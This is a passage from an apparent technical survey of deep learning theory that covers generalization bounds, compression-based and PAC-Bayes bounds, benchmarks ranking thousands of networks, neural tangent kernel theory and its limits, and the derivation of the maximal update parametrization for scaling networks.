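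Nagarajan and Kolter concede that their theorem does not apply to one-sided bounds, but argue that theorists did not really have any. VC and Rademacher bounds come from two-sided arguments. PAC-Bayes bounds are usually written in a form that looks one-sided, but the inequality behind them limits the divergence between the noisy network's training and test errors, which is small only if the two errors are close. In an appendix, Nagarajan and Kolter examine the two standard ways of turning a PAC-Bayes bound for a noisy network into one for the original network, and show that both have the same problem. For one of these methods, the bound in the linear example cannot be lower than about e^(−3/2), or 22%, although the true error is close to zero. That bound is poor but not vacuous, so this part of the case is weaker than the main theorem. They suspect that no purely one-sided method exists, but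 do not claim to have proved it.

### Ranking thousands of networks

Even vacuous bounds could be useful for choosing between two networks, since that requires knowing only which has the smaller generalization gap. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested whether complexity measures can make this comparison. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width) and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Repetitions and a second dataset, of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They stopped every run at the same training loss, because otherwise the loss alone would have predicted much of the difference in gap, and computed about 40 complexity measures for the trained networks.

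Their score is Kendall's τ, computed over all pairs of networks. A pair is in the right order if the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap. τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so it runs from −1 to 1, and a useless measure scores 0. A measure can score well just by tracking a single hyperparameter such as depth, so they also computed τ among networks that differ in only one hyperparameter and averaged the results over the seven hyperparameters.

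| Measure | τ, all pairs | Average over single hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from initialization | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Sharpness relative to each weight's size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
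| True gap plus random error of 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The spectral bound ranked about 77% of pairs of networks in the wrong order, which is worse than chance. Reversing its ranking would have beaten every other measure in the table except the true gap itself, but much of that predictive power came from depth, since deeper networks in this collection had smaller gaps and larger products of spectral norms.

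Sharpness did best. It measures how small a change to the weights is enough to raise the training error to 10%, and it comes from the same PAC-Bayes reasoning about noise. In its best version it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. (The path norm, which also did fairly well, adds up products of squared weights along every route from input to output.)

As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues scored the conventional wisdom for each hyperparameter in the same way, for instance that larger learning rates generalize better. The conventional ordering beat the best sharpness measure for dropout (0.969 against 0.148), depth (0.909 against 0.824) and batch size (0.652 against 0.570). Sharpness was slightly ahead for learning rate and weight decay, and clearly ahead for width and the choice of optimizer. Unlike these rules of thumb, sharpness can compare networks that differ in several settings at once,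 but only the rules can be used before training.

A measure of generalization can predict well on average and still fail systematically in some settings. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that a theory of generalization should hold across all the conditions it claims to cover, so its worst failures matter more than its average score. They evaluated 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and the Street View House Numbers dataset, using more than 1.6 million comparisons. Each comparison was between two settings that differed in one respect, such as depth 2 against depth 3, and they discarded differences too small to distinguish from chance. For every measure, they found at least one pair of settings in which it predicted the wrong direction of change in generalization for every random seed.

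One bad case out of hundreds is enough to fail this standard, so the breakdown by hyperparameter is more informative. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but some bounds based on the norms of the weight matrices increased with the size of the training set in certain small networks, which agrees with Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST result. Most measures failed to predict the effect of changing depth in most settings, although a few PAC-Bayes measures did better. Predictions about width were hard to judge because the networks were so overparameterized that only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons showed a difference above the noise. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that in this field "claims of progress outpace actual progress."

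### Compressing the network

The best defence of generalization bounds rests on a different measure, the number of bits needed to write the network down. The argument needs only the simple bound for a single classifier chosen in advance. Before seeing any data, fix a code that assigns a string of bits to each possible function, such that no string is the beginning of another. If h has a code of b(h) bits, the numbers 2^(−b(h)) then add up to at most 1. Give each function the share δ·2^(−b(h)) of the permitted failure probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function with a code satisfies

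R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((b(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

where R and R̂ are the population and sample errors, as before. This is nonuniform learning with one function in each subclass, and the permitted gap depends on how short a description the trained network has.

The bound automatically passes the random-label test. Writing down 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and for nearly all labellings no code can do it in much less. A network that has memorized the labels needs a description at least that long, and at that length the formula gives a gap of about 107%, which is vacuous, as it should be. A network trained on true labels can have a much shorter description because real labels follow patterns.

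Short enough descriptions are hard to find. At 32 bits per weight, the description of the small Inception network is far too long. With 50,000 images, the margin is below 100 percentage points only if the description is shorter than about 144,000 bits, which is less than a tenth of a bit per weight. Theorists get descriptions this short by changing how they train the network. For example, they can fix a random starting point and a random projection, both of which a short program can regenerate, and train only a few thousand coefficients that the projection spreads over all the weights. They then round each coefficient to one of a handful of values. If 5,000 coefficients take 3 bits each, the margin is about 32 percentage points.

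In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used PAC-Bayes to obtain the first widely noticed non-vacuous bound for an overparameterized network. They simplified MNIST to two classes, then used gradient descent to adjust the noise distribution around the trained weights and make the bound as small as possible. The bound was about 16%, while the noisy network's actual test error was about 3%. Neyshabur and colleagues note that the bound also distinguished true labels from random ones. In 2019, Zhou and others combined PAC-Bayes with compression to obtain a non-vacuous bound on ImageNet.

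Nagarajan and Kolter note in a survey of existing bounds that the successful bounds of Dziugaite and Roy and of Zhou apply to a noisy, re-optimized or compressed network, not to the one that ordinary training produced. In the linear example, deleting the noise weights w₂ also gives a classifier with a good bound, but they prove that no uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the original classifier. A defender of these bounds can reply that if the compressed network predicts nearly as well, it is the one to deploy.

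Bounds have since become more favourable for language models, because these train on far more data. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type models in a compressible form. Their bound on the loss was about 12 bits per token (a word or piece of a word), while uniform guessing over the vocabulary gives a loss of 15.6 bits. Their bound on the error in predicting the next token was about 96%. Both bounds are non-vacuous, but neither is close to the models' actual performance. The same group later extended the method to models with tens of billions of weights by counting each token, instead of each document, as a data point.

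Finzi and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, study models whose training data grow in proportion to their size. The number of weights per token is then constant, so the simple formula would give the same gap at every size. Their bound also depends on how much the loss varies between tokens and on how much accuracy a model loses when its weights are rounded to a few bits. Both quantities fall as models grow, and so does the bound. This gives a reason why larger models do better, although engineers already knew that they do.

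Andrew Gordon Wilson, who worked on these language-model bounds, uses them in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) to argue more broadly that existing frameworks, PAC-Bayes and countable-class bounds like the one above, already account for the supposed puzzles, and that the puzzles are not special to neural networks. For example, a polynomial of very high degree can fit pure noise, but it also fits a smooth curve when one is enough, provided the penalty on each coefficient rises with the degree of its term. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, which keeps every function available but favors the simple ones. He grants that other aspects of deep learning are more distinctive, including how networks learn their own representations.

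The compression bound supports Wilson's view, but it only certifies a network after training. It does not predict from the architecture and data that SGD will find a compressible function, which is what an engineer would want to know in advance. Daniel Hsu (2020) had raised the same difficulty about margin bounds in *Discussion on generalization and margins*, noting that bounds evaluated after training do not directly analyse the bias that led training to the solution.

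### Competing with a held-out test set

For practical decisions, the alternative to these bounds is a held-out test set, to which the single-classifier bound applies directly. With 10,000 test images and 95% confidence, the true error exceeds the measured one by at most 1.2 percentage points, whatever the network's size. Choosing the best of 1,000 finished networks on the same test set raises that margin to only 2.2 points. For a compression bound to match 1.2 points with 50,000 training images, the network would have to compress to about 17 bits, roughly two letters of text.

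Dziugaite and colleagues call the test-set estimate "essentially silent" as a theory, because it depends on every detail of one network and one distribution and cannot explain why one architecture generalizes better than another. That is a good reason to study bounds, but it doesn't give someone training a network a reason to compute one. A training-set bound does have an advantage when labelled examples are so scarce that holding any back would hurt training. Developers of large language models, by contrast, have plenty of data. In a single pass over it, the loss on each new batch, measured before the model updates on that batch, already estimates the loss on fresh text, and the generalization gap that the bounds limit is close to zero.

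No widely used training recipe appears to rely on the value of such a bound, though the ideas behind the bounds have had more influence. Bartlett and colleagues mention that others had already used the Lipschitz constant successfully as a regularizer. The closest thing to a practical success is sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that Foret and others, including two of Jiang's co-authors, published in 2020. At each step, it looks for a small change to the weights that raises the loss, then updates the weights to lower the loss at that worse point. Foret and colleagues motivated the method with a PAC-Bayes bound, and it improved test accuracy on several image benchmarks at about twice the computation per step. However, they showed the improvement on held-out data rather than through the bound, and in 2022 Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that the bound does not adequately explain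 why the method works.

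## The neural tangent kernel

Theorists can evaluate the bounds in the previous section only after training. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) found a case in which the result of training can be calculated in advance. As the width of a network's hidden layers approaches infinity, training by gradient descent approaches kernel regression, an older method that predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The similarity function is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which at infinite width depends only on the architecture and the scale of the initial weights.

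Researchers studied infinitely wide networks before the neural tangent kernel. In 1994, Radford Neal showed that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and random weights is a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The output is a sum of many small independent contributions, one per neuron, so the central limit theorem applies. In 2018, Jaehoon Lee and colleagues extended the result to deep networks, as did Alexander Matthews and colleagues independently. Their work covered networks before training, or with only the last layer trained. Jacot and colleagues worked out what happens when every layer trains.

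### From a network to a kernel

Take a network with a single output f(x; w) and initial weights w₀. For weights close to w₀, a first-order expansion gives

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output, not of the loss. The right-hand side is linear in w but still nonlinear in x. It is a linear regression model whose features for an input x are the entries of ∇f(x; w₀), one for each weight in the network.

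Suppose that training minimizes half the sum of squared errors on n examples, with steps so small that time t is effectively continuous. The weights then move at the rate dw/dt = −Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)∇f(xⱼ). By the chain rule, the output on any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

K, the NTK, is large for two inputs if the same changes to the weights move both outputs, so correcting an error on one also changes the prediction for the other. So far the equation is exact for any network width, but K changes as the weights change, which usually makes the equation impossible to solve.

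Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, write the same equation for all the training examples together. If u is the list of outputs on the training inputs, y the list of labels and H the n × n matrix with entries K(xᵢ, xⱼ), then

du/dt = −H(u − y)

If H never changes, the solution is simple. The errors split into independent patterns, the eigenvectors of H, and the error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt). Training learns patterns with large eigenvalues first, and if every eigenvalue is positive, the training error goes to zero. For a network whose initial output is zero, the final prediction is

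f(x) = k(x)ᵀH⁻¹y

where k(x) lists the similarities between x and the n training inputs. This is the standard formula of kernel regression.

For some networks one can write down the infinite-width kernel. If a network has one hidden layer, its nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero, and two inputs of length 1 lie at an angle θ to each other, the formula of Arora and colleagues reduces to

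K(θ) = cos θ · (π − θ)/π + [sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ]/π

The kernel K(θ) is 2 for identical inputs, 0.94 at 60 degrees, 0.32 at 90 degrees and 0 for opposite inputs. After training on a single example with label 1, the network's prediction at angle θ is K(θ)/K(0), or 0.47 at 60 degrees and 0.16 at 90 degrees. The term before the plus sign comes from training the hidden layer and the bracket from training the output layer. Jacot and colleagues point out that the lower layers also learn in this limit, through many tiny changes that add up, although people sometimes say that only the last layer does.

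### Why each weight barely moves

The theory depends on H staying constant, and a network with one hidden layer of m neurons shows why it does. Write the network as

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼσ(bⱼ · x)

with all the initial aⱼ and bⱼ random and of size about 1. A sum of m random terms of either sign has a size of about √m, so the factor 1/√m keeps the initial output near 1. It also makes the gradient with respect to each aⱼ small, about 1/√m. During training, however, the weights all move in directions that reduce the error, and their effects add up instead of cancelling. If each of m weights moves by 1/√m and each move changes the output by 1/√m times that amount, the total change is m · (1/√m) · (1/√m) = 1. With 10,000 neurons, each weight moves by about 0.01. The gradients change by a similarly small fraction, so the kernel stays close to its initial value. That initial value also stops being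 random as m grows, because the kernel is an average over many independent neurons.

Jacot and colleagues proved both facts for deep fully connected networks, but they took the layer widths to infinity one after another and covered only a finite training time. Arora and colleagues gave a proof for fully trained networks of finite, equal layer widths. The width their proof requires grows polynomially with the number of examples, which makes it far larger than the widths engineers use.

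Scaling up a model's output can produce the same behaviour as increasing its width. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, subtract a model's initial output so that it starts at zero, then multiply the result by a constant α. The weights then have to move only about 1/α as far to fit the same labels. For large α, almost any differentiable model, however small, trains as if it were its own first-order expansion. Chizat and colleagues call this lazy training and argue that it occurs in wide networks because the usual scaling of the initial weights has the same effect as a large α.

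### Training curves and test errors

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) compared the equation's solution with real training in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. They trained a network with five hidden layers of width 2,048 to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 images, using 256 examples. The solution closely matched the network's outputs on individual images, the paths of individual weights, and the training and test losses. It also matched the mean and spread of the outputs throughout training for 100 networks of width 8,192 that differed only in their random initial weights. These are prior predictions in the strict sense, because the equation gives the whole curve before training, without a fitted constant.

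The same calculation settled the narrower question of whether training an infinitely wide network by gradient descent amounts to Bayesian inference. If only the last layer trains, the trained networks are draws from a Bayesian posterior. Lee and colleagues showed that if all layers train, the outputs still follow a normal distribution, but that distribution is generally not the posterior of any probabilistic model. This is one of the few cases in which theorists can calculate the difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference exactly.

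The largest test used the full CIFAR-10 training set and a wide residual network with 1,024 channels per layer. (A residual network has connections that carry signals past some of its layers.) Lee and colleagues trained both the network and its first-order expansion with SGD, and the two behaved similarly. They concluded that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks may be operating in the regime" they had studied. However, they kept the learning rate small, and they found that the approximation error grows with dataset size unless the network also gets wider.

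The kernel equation also explains some of the random-label results. A wide network can fit any labels if all the eigenvalues of H are positive, which Jacot and colleagues proved for inputs on a sphere and most nonlinearities. True labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels spread over all the eigenvectors, including those with tiny eigenvalues, and so take longer to fit. Five of the six researchers who wrote the exact-computation paper made this argument in another 2019 paper and derived from it a generalization bound that is larger for random labels. The experiments came first, so this explanation was a retrodiction.

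For test error, the theory needs the kernel's eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenfunctions over the whole distribution of inputs, not only over the training set. An eigenfunction is a pattern such as a wave of a certain frequency, and any target function is a sum of such patterns with coefficients vᵢ. In 2021, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan derived the average test error with methods from statistical physics, and in 2023 James Simon and others gave it a simpler form. For n training examples without label noise, find the number κ for which

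Σᵢ Lᵢ = n, where Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

Lᵢ is the learnability of eigenfunction i, the share of it that the model recovers on average. The expected squared error on new data is then

test error = [n/(n − ΣLᵢ²)] · Σᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ²

The learnabilities always add up to n, the number of training examples, and the eigenvalues determine how this total is divided among the eigenfunctions. Suppose a kernel has ten eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1 and a thousand with eigenvalue 0.001, and there are 50 examples. Solving for κ gives about 0.024. The learnability is then 0.98 for each of the ten eigenfunctions and 0.04 for each of the thousand. The test error is 0.07% of the target's variance if the target is one of the ten, and 119% if it is one of the thousand, which is worse than always guessing zero.

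The derivation treats the eigenfunctions as normally distributed random variables. This is false for images, so the formula needed experimental tests. Simon and colleagues show that the formula closely matches measured test errors, and count it among the exact results that a theory of deep learning can already offer. It is also the basis of kernel explanations for peaks in test error, which occur when the factor in square brackets becomes very large, and for power-law learning curves, which occur when the eigenvalues fall slowly.

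The formula's weakness as a forecast is that it requires measuring the eigenvalues and the coefficients vᵢ on real data, and the coefficients require labels. In 2025, Dhruva Karkada and others reduced the necessary measurements to the covariance of the inputs and a decomposition of the target into polynomials. They used these to predict learning curves on several image datasets, but the predictions were still for kernel models.

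### The gap on ordinary networks

If ordinary networks were close to the infinite-width limit, replacing a network with its exact kernel would hardly change the accuracy. To test this, Arora and colleagues found an efficient way to compute the kernel for convolutional networks, the standard type for images. They compared kernels and networks on all of CIFAR-10, without data augmentation or other additions that have no counterpart in the kernel. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Pooling means the network averages each channel over the whole image before its last layer.

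| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97 | 64.47 | 63.81 | 70.47 |
| 4 | 60.20 | 65.52 | 80.93 | 75.93 |
| 6 | 64.11 | 66.03 | 83.75 | 76.73 |
| 11 | 69.48 | 65.90 | 82.92 | 77.43 |
| 21 | 75.57 | 64.09 | 83.30 | 77.08 |

The best kernel reached 77.43% accuracy, ten points above the previous record for a method with a fixed kernel, but the corresponding network was about five and a half points better. Arora and colleagues concluded that theories of the NTK regime probably cannot fully explain the success of neural networks. The results without pooling are even worse for the theory, because extra depth hardly helped the kernels but raised the network's accuracy by more than 15 points. The kernels were more accurate at three to six layers, but at 21 layers the network was ahead by more than 11 points.

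Chizat and colleagues found much larger gaps by making standard networks lazy. They trained VGG-11, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, multiplying its output by a factor α that ranged from 1 to 10⁷. Accuracy dropped as α grew and then levelled off. In a comparison with wider networks, VGG-11 reached 89.7% with normal training and 61.7% with lazy training. A residual network's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 56.7%.

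These gaps of 28 and 34 points overstate how much accuracy is lost by fixing the kernel. The lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on their own training data, although a linear model with so many weights should be able to fit it exactly. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, because the eigenvalues are so unequal that gradient descent makes almost no progress in the directions with small eigenvalues. Arora and colleagues avoided the problem by computing H⁻¹y directly. But the lazy networks also did worse than older methods with random or hand-designed features, which reached between 82% and 84%, so the first-order expansion of VGG-11 does not capture what makes the network good at classifying images.

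Comparing methods at a single dataset size can mislead, since the better method for 1,000 images may be the worse one for 100,000. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) therefore measured how fast the error falls as the number of training images, n, grows. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of artificial images that resemble CIFAR-10. They fitted a power law, error ∝ n^(−β), to the errors of the network, its infinite-width kernel, and the kernel computed from the finite network's initial weights. The last column of the table is calculated from β.

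| Model | β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | about 10 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | about 26 times |
| Finite network's initial kernel | 0.185 | about 42 times |

If these power laws continue, the network's advantage grows without limit with more data. The result held with different learning rates, with full-batch training, and without momentum and early stopping. It also held at very different widths, with β at 0.276 for a width of 16 and 0.279 for a width of 1,024. Vyas and colleagues tested only two-class problems on two image datasets, and they do not claim that the result holds for every dataset and architecture.

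For the scaling Vyas and colleagues used, theorems prove that a wide enough network must agree with the infinite-width kernel. Since their network performed better than the kernel, they reasoned that widening it would eventually make it worse. With the training set fixed at 4,000 images, test error first fell as they increased the width, then began to rise towards the kernel's error. The deterioration was clearer on a second task, deciding whether the digit in a photograph of a house number is odd or even, where they could go up to a width of 4,096 with 1,000 examples. The theory thus made a correct and surprising prediction about the direction of the change, though the prediction is also a reason not to use the infinite-width limit.

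Vyas and colleagues also tracked the kernel during training. The network behaved like its initial kernel for about the first 140 batches, or half a pass through the data. After that it no longer did, and its current kernel kept improving for most of the remaining training. Earlier researchers had reported that the kernel changes quickly in the first few passes and then slows down. Vyas and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of axes, because the improvement is close to a straight line when error and time are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

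The rising curvature that Cohen and others measured in 2021 is further evidence that networks leave the lazy regime. With a squared loss and a fixed kernel, the curvature would stay constant, because the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian are those of the kernel matrix H. The kernel must therefore change in networks whose curvature climbs to 2/η.

### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

The neural tangent kernel does not capture feature learning, which is a change during training in how the hidden layers represent the data. Researchers disagree on the exact definition, but Simon and colleagues write that at a minimum the hidden layers' response to a given input has to change. That response does not change in the infinite-width limit of Jacot and colleagues. The random initial weights w₀ determine the features ∇f(x; w₀) before training starts, and training changes only how the network combines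 them.

The learnability formula can be used to estimate the NTK's error on a target that depends on one unknown direction. Suppose the inputs have 1,000 entries and are spread evenly over a sphere, and the target is the square of the input's component along that direction. The NTK of a fully connected network with normally distributed initial weights depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, so it treats all directions alike. It therefore has the same eigenvalue, and hence the same learnability, for all of the about 500,000 independent quadratic patterns. With 50,000 examples, the learnabilities add up to at most 50,000, so each is at most 0.1, and the model's error is at least 0.9², or 81%, of the target's variance. A network that can turn its hidden weights towards the right direction only has to learn the 1,000 numbers that specify it. Simon and colleagues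 cite several proofs that trained networks need fewer examples than kernel methods for targets of this kind.

Vyas and colleagues investigated how much of real networks' advantage over their initial kernels comes from changes in the kernel during training. They trained a network on n images, computed the kernel from its final weights, and ran kernel regression with it on the same images. This nearly reproduced the network's accuracy, so the change in the kernel was enough to explain the advantage. But a kernel learned from a fixed number of images improved more slowly than the network as the dataset grew. With the kernel learned from 64,000 images, β was only 0.097. To forecast a real network's learning curve, a theorist would need to know how the kernel changes at every dataset size, which the infinite-width limit was meant to make unnecessary.

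Neural networks can learn features even at infinite width. Dividing the output by m instead of √m means the weights have to move by an amount that does not shrink with width, so the hidden layers keep changing even in the limit. Simon and colleagues conclude that the NTK limit is probably not the right infinite-width limit to study.

### Claimed practical uses

The kernel itself can be used as a classifier. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2019) released *Neural Tangents*, a Python library in which a user defines an architecture once and obtains both a finite network and its infinite-width kernel. The theory came first here, since nobody would have written down these kernels without it. Arora and others reported in a follow-up paper that NTK classifiers did better than random forests, a standard method, on a collection of small tabular datasets. The exact convolutional kernel is hard to use on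 large image datasets, because the computation grows with the square of the number of images and the square of the number of pixels.

Arora and colleagues also suggested choosing an architecture by computing each candidate's kernel on a small sample and training the network whose kernel was most accurate. They found that kernel accuracies with 2,000 training images correlated strongly with the accuracies of the full networks. But much of that correlation comes from the difference between networks with and without pooling. Among those without pooling, the small-sample kernels were most accurate at six layers, but the six-layer network reached only 64.11%, compared with 75.57% for the 21-layer network. Arora and colleagues left larger tests to future work.

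Fourier features for coordinate networks are a more successful application. A coordinate network takes a position, such as that of a pixel, and outputs the colour there. A fully connected network that receives the raw coordinates produces a blurred picture. Matthew Tancik and others explained the blur in 2020 using the NTK. Its eigenvalues fall rapidly with frequency in this setting, so fine detail would take far too long to learn. To fix this, they replaced the position v with the values cos(2πb · v) and sin(2πb · v) for many random vectors b. The inner product of two encoded positions v and v′ is then a sum of terms cos(2πb · (v − v′)). A wider spread of the vectors b makes this inner product fall faster with distance, which lets the network learn finer detail.

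Sines and cosines were already in use before this analysis. A few months earlier, several of the same researchers had published NeRF, a system for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes, which used a fixed set of them because it improved the results. The kernel analysis explained why this worked and led to the random version, but Tancik and others still found the best spread for each task by trial. The random features come from the 2007 paper for which Rahimi and Recht received their award.

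Data attribution tries to estimate how a model's prediction would change if some of its training examples were removed. Retraining the model many times would answer this but takes a lot of computation. TRAK, which Sung Min Park and others introduced in 2023, instead replaces the trained network with its first-order expansion around the final weights, compresses the gradients with a random projection, and applies a known formula for removing examples from a linear model. NTK theory came before TRAK, but statisticians had used similar approximations for decades before the NTK. The infinite-width theorems do not justify TRAK, because it uses the kernel after training. The evidence for it comes from experiments in which the researchers retrained models on subsets of the data and compared the results with TRAK's estimates.

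A fixed kernel is more plausible for fine-tuning, in which practitioners adapt a pretrained language model to a new task, than for training from random weights. The pretrained model already has useful features, so its weights may need to change only a little. Malladi and others tested this in 2023 on 14 language tasks. When they phrased a task as filling in a missing word, which the model had learned to do in pretraining, fine-tuning often behaved like regression with the pretrained model's kernel. This result explains a practice that was already widespread. It also gives a condition for when the kernel description should work, which practitioners can check before fine-tuning.

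In 2025, Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland used the finite network's kernel to study how a single fine-tuning step on one answer changes the probability of others. They applied it to direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Practitioners had already noticed that this method can lower the probability of the preferred answers as well as the rejected ones. Ren and Sutherland traced this to rejected answers that are already very unlikely. Pushing such an answer down further moves most of the freed probability to the model's most likely answer, which may be neither answer in the pair. Based on this analysis, they proposed first training the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones are no longer so unlikely, and reported better results.

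## Scaling rules for wider networks

The maximal update parametrization, or μP, is what people most often name as deep learning theory's clearest practical success. It is a set of rules for adjusting the initial weights and learning rates as a network gets wider. It came from an infinite-width limit in which the features keep changing during training, unlike the limit behind the neural tangent kernel, in which they stay fixed. Training a model with billions of weights hundreds of times to find its best learning rate is too expensive, but doing this with a small model is cheap. Under μP, the best settings for the small model should also be close to the best for the large one, so engineers can use hyperparameter transfer, which means tuning the small model and copying its settings to the large one.

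### Keeping signals the same size

μP grew out of an older question, how large the initial weights should be. Suppose a neuron receives m signals of size about 1 and adds them up with random weights of variance v. The sum then has variance mv. If mv is above 1, signals grow from layer to layer, and if it is below 1, they fade. In 2010, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio made the same calculation for gradients, which travel backwards through the network, so that the number of outputs matters instead of the number of inputs. As a compromise they set the variance to 2/(inputs + outputs).

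In 2015, Kaiming He and others noted that a nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero halves the squared signal at each layer, so they doubled the variance of the initial weights to 2/m. With Glorot's variance and equal layer widths, 30 layers would shrink the squared signal by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. The researchers trained a 30-layer network with their variance, but the same network made no progress with Glorot's. Both formulas take only a few lines to derive, and practitioners still use them routinely.

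In 2016, Ben Poole and others, and then Samuel Schoenholz and others, developed this kind of calculation into a theory of signal propagation through wide random networks. Write the variance of the weights as s²/m. In a very wide network the input z of each neuron is normally distributed, for the same reason as in Neal's result, so one can calculate the average effect of a layer. The important number is

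χ = s² · average of σ′(z)²

where σ′ is the slope of the nonlinearity. Each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearly identical inputs by χ, and on the way back it multiplies the squared size of the gradient by the same factor. If χ is 0.9, fifty layers reduce both to about 0.5% of their original size, and the network can hardly tell the inputs apart. If χ is 1.1, both grow 117-fold. The nonlinearity that zeroes negative numbers has slope 1 half of the time and slope 0 otherwise, so χ = s²/2, which equals 1 exactly at He's choice of s² = 2.

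Schoenholz and others calculated how many layers a signal can pass through before it fades, for each choice of weight and bias variance, and predicted that networks much deeper than this would not train. In their experiments, networks trained up to about six times the calculated depth. The theory had correctly predicted how this limit would vary with the variances, but the factor of six came from the experiments. In 2018, Lechao Xiao and others used the theory to choose initial weights for a plain convolutional network with 10,000 layers, which they then trained. Few engineers needed this, because residual connections and normalization layers, which rescale signals, had already made deep networks trainable.

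### From two layers to any architecture

Signal propagation theory describes a network before training. In 2018, four groups of researchers worked out a limit that covers training too, for networks with one hidden layer:

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼσ(bⱼ · x)

This formula differs from the NTK's only in dividing by m instead of √m, which lets the hidden layer keep learning features if the learning rates are suitable. The output is now an average over neurons, so it depends only on the distribution of the pairs (aⱼ, bⱼ). Training updates each neuron using the network's error, which depends on the other neurons only through this average. Physicists call this kind of description a mean-field theory. As m grows, the randomness averages out and the distribution of neurons follows a deterministic equation.

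For a few years nobody knew how to extend this limit to deeper networks. Greg Yang, then at Microsoft, had worked with Schoenholz on signal propagation and found a way in a series of papers called *Tensor Programs*, beginning in 2019. He wrote a network's whole computation, including its gradient steps, as a sequence of operations that either multiply by a random matrix or apply a function entry by entry. He then proved that as the width grows, the entries of each vector in the sequence behave like independent draws from a distribution that can be calculated step by step. Nearly every architecture in use can be written in this form.

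In 2020, Yang and Edward Hu used this result to classify the ways of scaling a network with width. They let the initial size of the weights, the learning rate and a constant multiplier each vary as some power of the width, separately for each layer. Many combinations make the signals explode or prevent the network from learning. Of the rest, some turn the network into a kernel method at infinite width, and the others let it learn features. μP is the combination in which every layer learns as much as it can without making the signals explode.

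### Deriving the rule

A small linear network is enough to find the powers of the width that μP uses. Let the input x be a single number, and let

h = ux,  g = Wh,  f = v · g

where u and v are lists of m weights and W is an m × m matrix. The derivation uses the same fact about sums as the NTK's: m terms of size 1 add up to about √m if their signs are random, as with initial weights, and to m if training has lined them up.

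The entries of h and g must have size about 1 at every width, and one training step must change them and the output by amounts that do not depend on the width. We assume the optimizer is Adam, the usual choice for language models. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η per step.

- Each entry of h depends on a single input weight in u. These weights can therefore start at size 1 and keep the same learning rate at every width.
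- Each entry gᵢ is a sum of m terms Wᵢⱼhⱼ with random signs, so the hidden weights should start at size 1/√m. The gradient for Wᵢⱼ is proportional to hⱼ. In one step, the weights in row i therefore all move by η in directions that push gᵢ the same way, and gᵢ changes by about ηm. To keep this constant, η must be proportional to 1/m.
- The output f is also a sum of m terms, so the learning rate for v must be proportional to 1/m for the same reason. The initial weights in v have to shrink like 1/m too. The step in W changes g in a direction that lines up with v, so with output weights of the usual size, 1/√m, the output would change by about m · (1/√m) = √m.

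The table shows what happens to the settings when a network becomes 16 times wider. "Usual" means the default in common software, which uses one learning rate for all layers.

| Weights | Initial size, usual | Initial size, μP | Adam learning rate, usual | Adam learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden | divided by 4 | divided by 4 | unchanged | divided by 16 |
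| Output | divided by 4 | divided by 16 | unchanged | divided by 16 |

Suppose the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.001. One step then changes each hidden signal by about 256 × 0.001 = 0.26. At width 4,096, the same rate would change it by 4.1, several times the signal's size. Dividing the hidden layer's rate by 16, to 0.0000625, brings the change back to 0.26.

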